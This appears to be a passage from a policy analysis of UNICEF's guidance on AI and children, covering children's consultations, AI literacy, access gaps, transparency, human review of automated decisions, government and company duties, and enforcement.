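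Later consultations suggest that the main concerns have lasted. *Children's perspectives on their best interests and AI* (Özkul and Vosloo, 2025) reports that when UNICEF asked children aged 10 to 17 in seven countries about their best interests online, AI came up in every country, although the researchers had not made it a focus. In the *Me & AI* survey, 69% said AI should never replace family time and 66% said it should never replace teachers, but only 41% said the same of doctors and therapists. Asked what AI should never be allowed to do, 60% chose making fake images or videos of people, and 53% chose designs that manipulate children or make them addicted. Half held the companies that build AI responsible for making it safe, while only 22% named children themselves.

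Those findings reached world leaders on 22 September 2026, at a meeting in New York during the UN General Assembly chaired by the presidents of France and Kenya and the prime ministers of Spain and Australia. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, whose office had helped run the survey, told them that children are "often the last to be asked for their views". According to Global Issues' *'Ask us first'* (2026), the children's central demand was to be heard before adults make decisions. In their own report, the children also called for enforceable laws, labels on AI-generated content, simple ways to report problems and less addictive design.

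The survey averaged 23 children per country, used a sample that was far from random, and allowed only multiple-choice answers. But 13 children and young people helped to shape the questions, interpret the results and write the recommendations. In 2020, UNICEF designed the workshops and adults wrote up the results, so the newer project comes closer to what requirement 2 describes.

### Preparing children

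Requirement 8 is about AI literacy, which UNICEF's draft divides into knowledge of basic ideas about AI and data, skills such as simple AI programming, and attitudes about the ethics of AI. Children should also learn their rights as users. For example, an AI-literate twelve-year-old would know that a chatbot's answers can sound certain and still be wrong, be able to check them elsewhere, and have thought about whether to hand in a chatbot's essay as her own.

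Some of the draft's reasoning is out of date. Programming matters less now that chatbots write code on request. UNICEF also wanted schools to teach critical thinking and emotional intelligence because AI systems were "not capable of" them. A better reason in 2026 is that AI does much of a pupil's thinking well enough that she may never practise it herself. In the *Me & AI* survey, 42% of children worried about losing critical thinking skills, and 41% wanted schools and adults to teach them how to rely less on AI. Savera, a young New Zealander who worked on the report, fears that AI will erode "the habit of struggling through difficult thinking".

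Teachers and parents also need to learn about AI. UNICEF suggests that countries have teachers assess their own knowledge of AI and then train them where it falls short. It recommends awareness campaigns for parents, including advice on household rules, but accepts that many parents have little time and that schools must fill the gap. Five years later, ITU (2025) still listed the lack of AI literacy among children, teachers and parents as a challenge.

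UNICEF's *Snapshot of AI Usage and Concerns Among Children and Parents*, a June 2026 brief on a survey in ten countries, reports that children with better digital skills were more likely to have used AI in every country, but in most countries were no more likely to worry about it. Digital skills alone evidently do not make children more cautious, and UNICEF concludes that training should cover the risks explicitly.

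The brief is less convincing on strict parents. Their children were less likely to have tried AI, and UNICEF treats this as a harm of too much restriction. But a child loses out by not using AI only if it would have benefited her, and the brief describes the evidence for such benefits as patchy.

UNICEF is more careful about schools. Version 2.0 recommends AI in education "when it is appropriate", and in the draft UNICEF explains that this means when evidence shows benefits "without risks". This is most sensibly read as the standard for a new medicine, under which someone must demonstrate the benefits and they must outweigh the remaining risks, because a literal reading would rule out every product. UNICEF expects the largest gains for children whom schools now serve badly, such as those with special needs, so trials should include them.

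Many pupils already use AI for schoolwork without waiting for the evidence. On average across the ten countries, 60% of the children who had used AI had used it for homework, or about 13 million children. Schools have little control over the chatbots on pupils' phones, even if they decline to buy an AI tutor, so teaching AI literacy is more urgent than deciding whether to buy one.

The draft also encourages companies to run summer camps, give talks in schools and help develop teaching tools. UNICEF sets no conditions on this, although a company that teaches children about AI is also advertising to future customers. In version 3.0, UNICEF lists better support for learning as one of AI's new opportunities. UNICEF's *Skills for an AI world* describes a related project on poorer countries, particularly in Africa.

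### The enabling environment

Requirement 9 covers infrastructure, funding, research and international cooperation. In the draft, UNICEF says that child-centred policies need dedicated funding, especially in the Global South, and suggests incentives such as competitions and awards. Awards seem unlikely to outweigh the profit from a product that keeps children online. UNICEF also wants research on AI's short- and long-term effects that includes rural children, children with disabilities and children of different ages. It wants researchers to work with children as well as study them.

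On cooperation, the draft endorses shared public resources, including open AI models that anyone can download and run. Such models could help a ministry that cannot afford a commercial licence, but offenders have also used them to make sexual images of children. In the June 2026 brief, UNICEF asks governments to require safety tests before developers release these models.

The most concrete cooperation so far is a coalition of governments, UN agencies, technology companies and civil society groups, launched in Geneva in July 2026 (UN News, *New coalition puts children's rights at the centre of the AI age*, 2026). Seventeen countries had joined by September. The coalition's plan for 2026 and 2027 includes common criteria for judging AI's effects on children and access to models for outside researchers (정, *딥페이크서 아이들 지키자"⋯유엔서 '아동용 AI 출시 전 점검' 논의*, 2026). In the long term, it wants services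 that advertise benefits for children to need approval before release. Common criteria would supply much of what the well-being proposal lacks. But the coalition's next step was to be a voluntary scheme for companies and governments, and Türk had told the September meeting that voluntary commitments "are not enough".

### Is there an AI divide?

UNICEF warned in 2020 of an emerging "AI divide", in which a few children enjoy the benefits of AI while all share the risks. It recommended investing in internet access at home and school and in suitable content and skills, and addressing the social barriers that keep children, especially girls, offline.

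The June 2026 brief allows a partial test. It reports household surveys that UNICEF and the polling company Ipsos ran in Armenia, Brazil, Colombia, the Dominican Republic, Jordan, Mexico, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Pakistan and Serbia. In each country they questioned about 1,000 internet users aged 12 to 17 and 1,000 of their parents or caregivers, in samples designed to be nationally representative. The brief compares the results with studies from richer places.

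| Group | Share who have used AI | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Children in the ten countries | 38% on average (18% to 50%) | Finished early 2025 |
| Their parents or caregivers | 12% on average | Finished early 2025 |
| Children in Europe | About 70% (40% to 100%) | About a year later |
| US teenagers aged 13 to 17 | 64% (chatbots only) | Published February 2026 |

The gap between children and their parents is the firmest result, because the same survey measured both groups at the same time. Children were over three times as likely as their parents to have used AI, which supports what the 2020 workshop participants suspected about their parents' knowledge. The gap matters most when a child asks AI for help with a worry. UNICEF (2026) puts the number who do so at more than 2 million, "or 1 in 10". That is a tenth of the children who have used AI, or roughly one in 25 of all the children surveyed.

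The gap between countries is real but hard to measure. UNICEF acknowledges that the European research came about a year later, and use probably grew everywhere in that year, so the table exaggerates the difference. But the survey also hides part of the gap, because none of its ten countries is in sub-Saharan Africa or among the world's poorest, and it left out children who don't use the internet. For example, if 60% of a country's children are online and 38% of those have tried AI, only about 23% of all its children have.

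Leaving out offline children also explains why the survey found so little inequality within countries. Boys and girls used AI at almost the same rate (39% and 38%), and the rates for urban and rural children hardly differed. The barriers that UNICEF described in 2020 mostly work by keeping girls or villages offline, so a survey of online children could not detect them. In half the countries, however, children of better-educated parents used AI more.

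All these figures count children who have tried AI at least once, so they are little evidence of whether it helped them. UNICEF warned about how AI's benefits are distributed, which nobody has yet measured. Governments can still act on part of the recommendation with some confidence, because a school internet connection is useful whatever AI turns out to do for children. But they should wait for the evidence that UNICEF asks for under requirement 8 before paying for every pupil to have a chatbot.

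## Transparency, accountability and the duties of governments and companies

Families can challenge a decision only if they know that software helped to make it. Requirement 6 of version 2.0 therefore combines transparency and accountability. UNICEF explains the requirement's six recommendations in the 2020 draft, under the same headings.

### Explaining AI to children

Under the draft, a child who uses an AI toy, chatbot or website has a right to an age-appropriate explanation of how the system works and how it uses and keeps the child's data. The explanation could be an animation. Developers should also make clear to children that they are dealing with a machine. The duty to explain extends to systems that children never see, such as software that ranks school applications.

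UNICEF adds that simpler language is not enough, and that developers and policymakers should be open about their aims and motives. This is useful because a cartoon could accurately explain how a video app picks the next clip, yet leave out that the company earns more the longer a child watches. A parent deciding whether to install the app needs to know about that incentive more than about how the app picks clips.

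Disclosure only protects children who notice the explanation, understand it, foresee what might go wrong and are free to stop using the product. A four-year-old whose toy says it is a computer program probably won't understand what that means, and may keep telling it secrets. Older children may understand the explanation but be unable to act on it. A pupil can't opt out of the software that allocates school places, and a lonely fourteen-year-old may know that an AI companion is a machine but still become attached to it.

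UNICEF's draft asks developers to protect children "regardless of children's understandings of the system", and forbids them to ignore or exploit a child's lack of understanding. Other products already have to meet this standard. In 2021 UNICEF compared AI with car seats, which have to protect toddlers who don't know what the seats are for. By this standard, a company can't defend a harmful feature by pointing to a notice that the child clicked through.

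### Leaving the final decision to a person

The draft also says that AI should not be the only input to major decisions about a child's life, such as a medical diagnosis, a welfare decision or a school place. A person should make the final decision, and the family should be told that AI contributed to it.

A council could formally comply with this and change very little. For example, if software ranks applications for school places and an official confirms 300 rankings in a seven-and-a-half-hour day, each gets 90 seconds, which is too little time to read a social worker's letter. The official also has a reason to agree with the software, because anyone who overrules it wrongly will have to explain why.

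The council could test whether the official adds anything by having officials decide a random sample of cases before seeing the software's ranking, then comparing those decisions with the usual ones. If officials working alone would decide a fifth of the cases differently, but almost never overrule a ranking they have seen, then the software is in effect making the decisions. UNICEF does not ask for such a test or specify how much time or authority the official needs.

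### What governments should do

In the draft, UNICEF asks governments to review their laws and pass new ones where necessary, because not every country has laws on the risks of AI and children's data. Governments should also set up oversight bodies that hear appeals, monitor children's safety and audit AI systems for violations of children's rights. Child rights experts should help design, carry out and evaluate the audits.

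Suppose the school software gives a boy low priority because it relies on old addresses, which are most often wrong for families in temporary housing. Under the draft, the council would tell the family that it had used software, and how. His mother could then spot the mistake and appeal to the oversight body, which would have the decision corrected. An audit would look for other children with the same problem, including those whose parents never complained.

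The draft calls for "timely redress" but sets no deadline, and a ruling in November does little for a boy whose school year began in September. It also doesn't say whether he could appeal without his mother. The joint UN statement published by ITU is clearer on this point, calling for child-friendly ways for both children and parents to report problems. It also asks states to give specific public bodies clear authority over AI and children's rights, to fund this work, and to make companies legally responsible for harm in proportion to its seriousness. Funding matters a lot because an oversight body without staff can do little more than collect complaints.

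Governments also buy AI. In version 3.0, UNICEF says that buying outside systems is increasingly common and brings responsibilities. Setting terms for these purchases may be the quickest way for a government to act, because a ministry can write conditions into a contract long before parliament passes a law. For example, it could demand an impact assessment, access for auditors and notice before the supplier changes the model. A small council has much less bargaining power with a large supplier and would do better to buy jointly with others.

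Version 3.0 puts regulation first, but *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Motion*, UNICEF's 2025 review of four jurisdictions, concludes that it is too early to tell which regulatory approach will protect children's rights most effectively. Version 3.0 points to relevant law in the child-related provisions of the EU's AI Act and in a Council of Europe convention on AI and human rights. But UNICEF states on its *Child Centric AI* page that no country has comprehensive AI regulation specifically for children.

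UNICEF argues against waiting to regulate AI, and notes that seat belts existed for decades before they were mandatory. The comparison is fair for dangers that are already obvious, such as chatbots that have sexual conversations with children. It is weaker for AI tutors, where a bad rule could keep a useful product from the children who need it most. Governments should probably regulate the obvious dangers now and plan to revise their other rules.

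### What companies should do

Requirement 7 of the 2021 guidance covers knowledge and commitment. In the draft, UNICEF asks for senior managers, developers and policymakers to be trained in child rights. It also wants leaders to commit themselves publicly enough that managers take concerns from ethics or development teams seriously. It warns that mentioning children's rights in the ethics chapter of an AI document does not achieve this.

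Comments at the July 2026 workshop suggest that the training is still necessary. According to UNICEF, one participant asked how a child is defined and suggested that it might mean children under 10. Others said that human rights, engineering, product and legal teams need to cooperate but work separately. They also said that no one person or department can handle AI governance, which happens "in every corner of the company". An engineer who notices that a chatbot flatters children into staying online may therefore have nobody obvious to tell. The draft recommends that managers listen but doesn't specify who should have the power to delay a launch, and a channel for concerns is of little use without that power.

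The 2025 requirement on responsible practice focuses on what companies do. The joint statement, which UNICEF signed, illustrates what this involves. Under it, companies should carry out regular audits and impact assessments, test their systems by trying to provoke harmful behaviour, and deal with the problems users report. ITU bases these duties on the UN's 2011 Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, under which companies should respect human rights wherever they operate.

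Version 3.0 also covers the AI supply chain, meaning the materials, labour and data that go into a system. UNICEF names two problems, child labour and datasets that contain harmful or illegal content. A child might mine minerals for computer hardware or label images at home through a parent's account. These children may never use the finished system, so a company that studied only its users would miss them.

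Developers collect vast numbers of training images from the web, and some of these may show child sexual abuse. Every copy of a dataset containing these images violates the child's privacy again, and a model trained on it may become better at making similar images. Developers can compare a digital fingerprint of each image with lists of known abuse images and delete the matches before training. This misses any image that is not yet on a list, and deleting an image after training does not change the model.

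A ten-person start-up that licenses a model can't inspect the mine or the dataset. It can still ask how the supplier checked them, and choose another supplier if it gets no answer. The companies that train the models and buy the hardware in bulk should bear most of the responsibility, because they have the access and the bargaining power.

### Does child-centred AI pay?

In the draft, UNICEF tells companies that putting children first "can create a competitive advantage and long-term sustainable value". It reasons that the public increasingly wants technology with proper safeguards, so a company that provides them will win customers and avoid scandals. Under the same requirement, it tells governments not to let economic incentives lead their AI strategies. The two pieces of advice are compatible only as long as protecting children's rights is also profitable.

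The commercial argument works only if parents can tell a safe product from an unsafe one. They can't see how a company tested its chatbot, so they depend on what the company discloses. Participants in the 2026 workshop called disclosure necessary and difficult. According to UNICEF, they worried about legal liability, public reaction, attention from regulators and inconsistent reporting rules. Some companies may also lack evidence they could disclose.

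Voluntary disclosure tends to reward companies that stay silent about their risks. For example, two companies may have equally risky chatbots. One publishes an assessment that lists three serious risks and explains how it is reducing them, while the other publishes only reassuring promises. Many parents will choose the second company's chatbot, and a lawyer looking for someone to sue will start with the first company.

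Safeguards can also lead a company to lose some of its adult customers. Workshop participants pointed out that many products have both child and adult users, and that stronger protection for children may make a product less useful or attractive to adults. Most paying customers of a general chatbot are presumably adults, so losing some of them could easily outweigh the benefit of gaining more trust from parents.

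UNICEF's *Child Rights and Responsible Technology* recommends what companies should disclose about children's rights in their ordinary financial and sustainability reports, and links these recommendations to existing reporting standards. This would help with inconsistent rules, but not with the fear of being sued. One workshop participant suggested disclosing in stages to trusted recipients. A regulator could then see the difficult findings first, though parents would still have little information.

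The draft's argument is strongest when the buyer is a school system or a ministry, which can demand evidence and reject a supplier that has none. For apps sold directly to families, the argument probably holds only if all companies have to disclose the same information or if parents can use a credible label to compare apps. In that case, much of the commercial advantage comes from regulation.

### Who has used the guidance

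For version 2.0, UNICEF published its roadmap for policymakers and its development canvas for AI software teams in English, French, Spanish and Arabic. UNICEF gives no figures for their use. At the 2026 workshop, participants repeatedly asked for practical tools, case studies and checklists, although UNICEF had already published all three. The participants either did not know about these materials or found them too general.

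Eight public and private organisations in Finland, Japan, Nigeria, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States tried out the draft and provided the case studies. They included two start-ups, Imìsí 3D from Nigeria and SomeBuddy from Finland. The largest company UNICEF names is H&M Group, the Swedish fashion retailer.

H&M already had nine principles for responsible AI and a 30-question checklist that it expected every AI project team to go through with a specialist. Neither treated children as a distinct group, according to UNICEF's *H&M Group case study*. During the pilot, H&M set up a working group to imagine how children might come into contact with its systems. It then revised its principles to separate children from other vulnerable groups, and added a question asking teams to consider a product's effects on children and include measures to protect their rights.

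H&M was a sensible choice of pilot because it had no AI products designed for children, yet one of its brands had tested a body scanner for making custom-fitted jeans, which teenagers might well want. The company also ran a debating club on invented products, including Mauricio, a voice assistant to which customers, many of them teenagers, confided their romances and desires. Staff had to argue over whether to use Mauricio to improve sales or shut it down, which is now a realistic question for any company with a chatbot.

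The case study doesn't show that any child was better off. Eleonore Pauwels wrote it for UNICEF with help from three members of H&M's AI team. Much of it concerns plans, such as involving children in thinking about future uses of AI. UNICEF does not report how many products the new question changed, or whether it stopped any. An outsider could have checked this by comparing checklists completed before and after the revision.

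Scotland is the clearest example of a government adopting the guidance. In November 2021, UNICEF reported that the Scottish government had formally adopted it as part of its national AI strategy. The government must have adopted the draft, since version 2.0 was not published until the end of that month. Adoption commits the government to an aim, but a strategy does not by itself require schools or companies to do anything.

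Scotland seems to have stayed interested. Version 3.0 of the guidance names the Children's Parliament and the Scottish AI Alliance, along with the Alan Turing Institute, among notable efforts on children and AI. Adopting the guidance may have contributed to this work, but it might have happened anyway. A Scottish council that rejected or changed an AI system because of the guidance would be better evidence that adoption mattered.

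### Is the guidance too vague, and who will enforce it?

Leiden Law Blog's complaint that the draft is vague applies at least as well to accountability as to fairness. UNICEF calls for "timely" redress, "sufficient" knowledge and a person "in the loop" without defining any of them. UNICEF anticipated this objection, writing in the draft that the text "must remain high-level" to suit different local conditions.

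This is a reasonable defence of some of the vagueness. Courts, school systems and languages differ, and an appeals procedure that suits Sweden may not suit Nepal. But no local condition justifies letting a company leave a child's complaint unanswered for a year. UNICEF could have set a few minimum standards and let countries exceed them. It has been more specific elsewhere, for instance when it called on governments to make possessing AI-generated abuse images a crime.

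According to UNICEF, workshop participants from among the guidance's intended users saw the lack of a globally recognised baseline for children's privacy and safety as a barrier. They accepted, however, that differing laws and norms would make such a baseline hard to apply.

Later agreements add political weight but little enforcement. ITU's joint statement is dated November 2025, and its signatories issued it in Geneva on 19 January 2026, according to CADE's *UN bodies issue joint statement on AI and children's rights*. The signatories include the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child, the International Labour Organization and the UN human rights office. The Committee's signature is probably the most useful, because states already report to it and it can ask what they have done about AI. A government that has done nothing would be embarrassed but not fined.

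Members of the coalition launched in July 2026 have promised to involve children in the design and oversight of AI. UN News reports that they regard this as a legal obligation under children's right to be heard. Seventeen countries had joined at the launch, including Brazil, France, Indonesia, Japan and Kenya. The United States and China, where most of the largest AI developers are based, had not. Their absence limits the coalition, but members can still regulate products sold in their own markets.

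Civil society groups argued for enforcement at the same Geneva meeting. 5Rights Foundation's *The inaugural Global Dialogue on AI Governance must deliver for children*, whose signatories include Amnesty International, finds "no shortage of principles, commitments, or guidance". That description covers UNICEF's guidance, though the statement does not single it out. The signatories want laws that require independent proof that an AI system is safe before children use it or are affected by it, with the burden of proof on companies rather than parents.

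They are right about who should carry the burden, but the rule would cover as much software as UNICEF's own test of scope, and no regulator could approve that much in advance. 5Rights Foundation also says that knowing what to do is no longer the challenge. That is true of AI companions that flirt with twelve-year-olds, but companies at the July workshop said they lacked robust evidence on how AI affects children's thinking and relationships. Approval before sale would work best for a short list of products with serious and testable dangers, starting with AI companions.

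At a Reuters conference in New York on 1 December 2026, UNICEF's executive director, Catherine Russell, also called for stronger government oversight of AI, according to Daily Sabah's *UNICEF chief urges tighter AI regulation to protect children* (2026). UNICEF can't fine a company or withdraw an app from sale, so it needs national regulators to do both.
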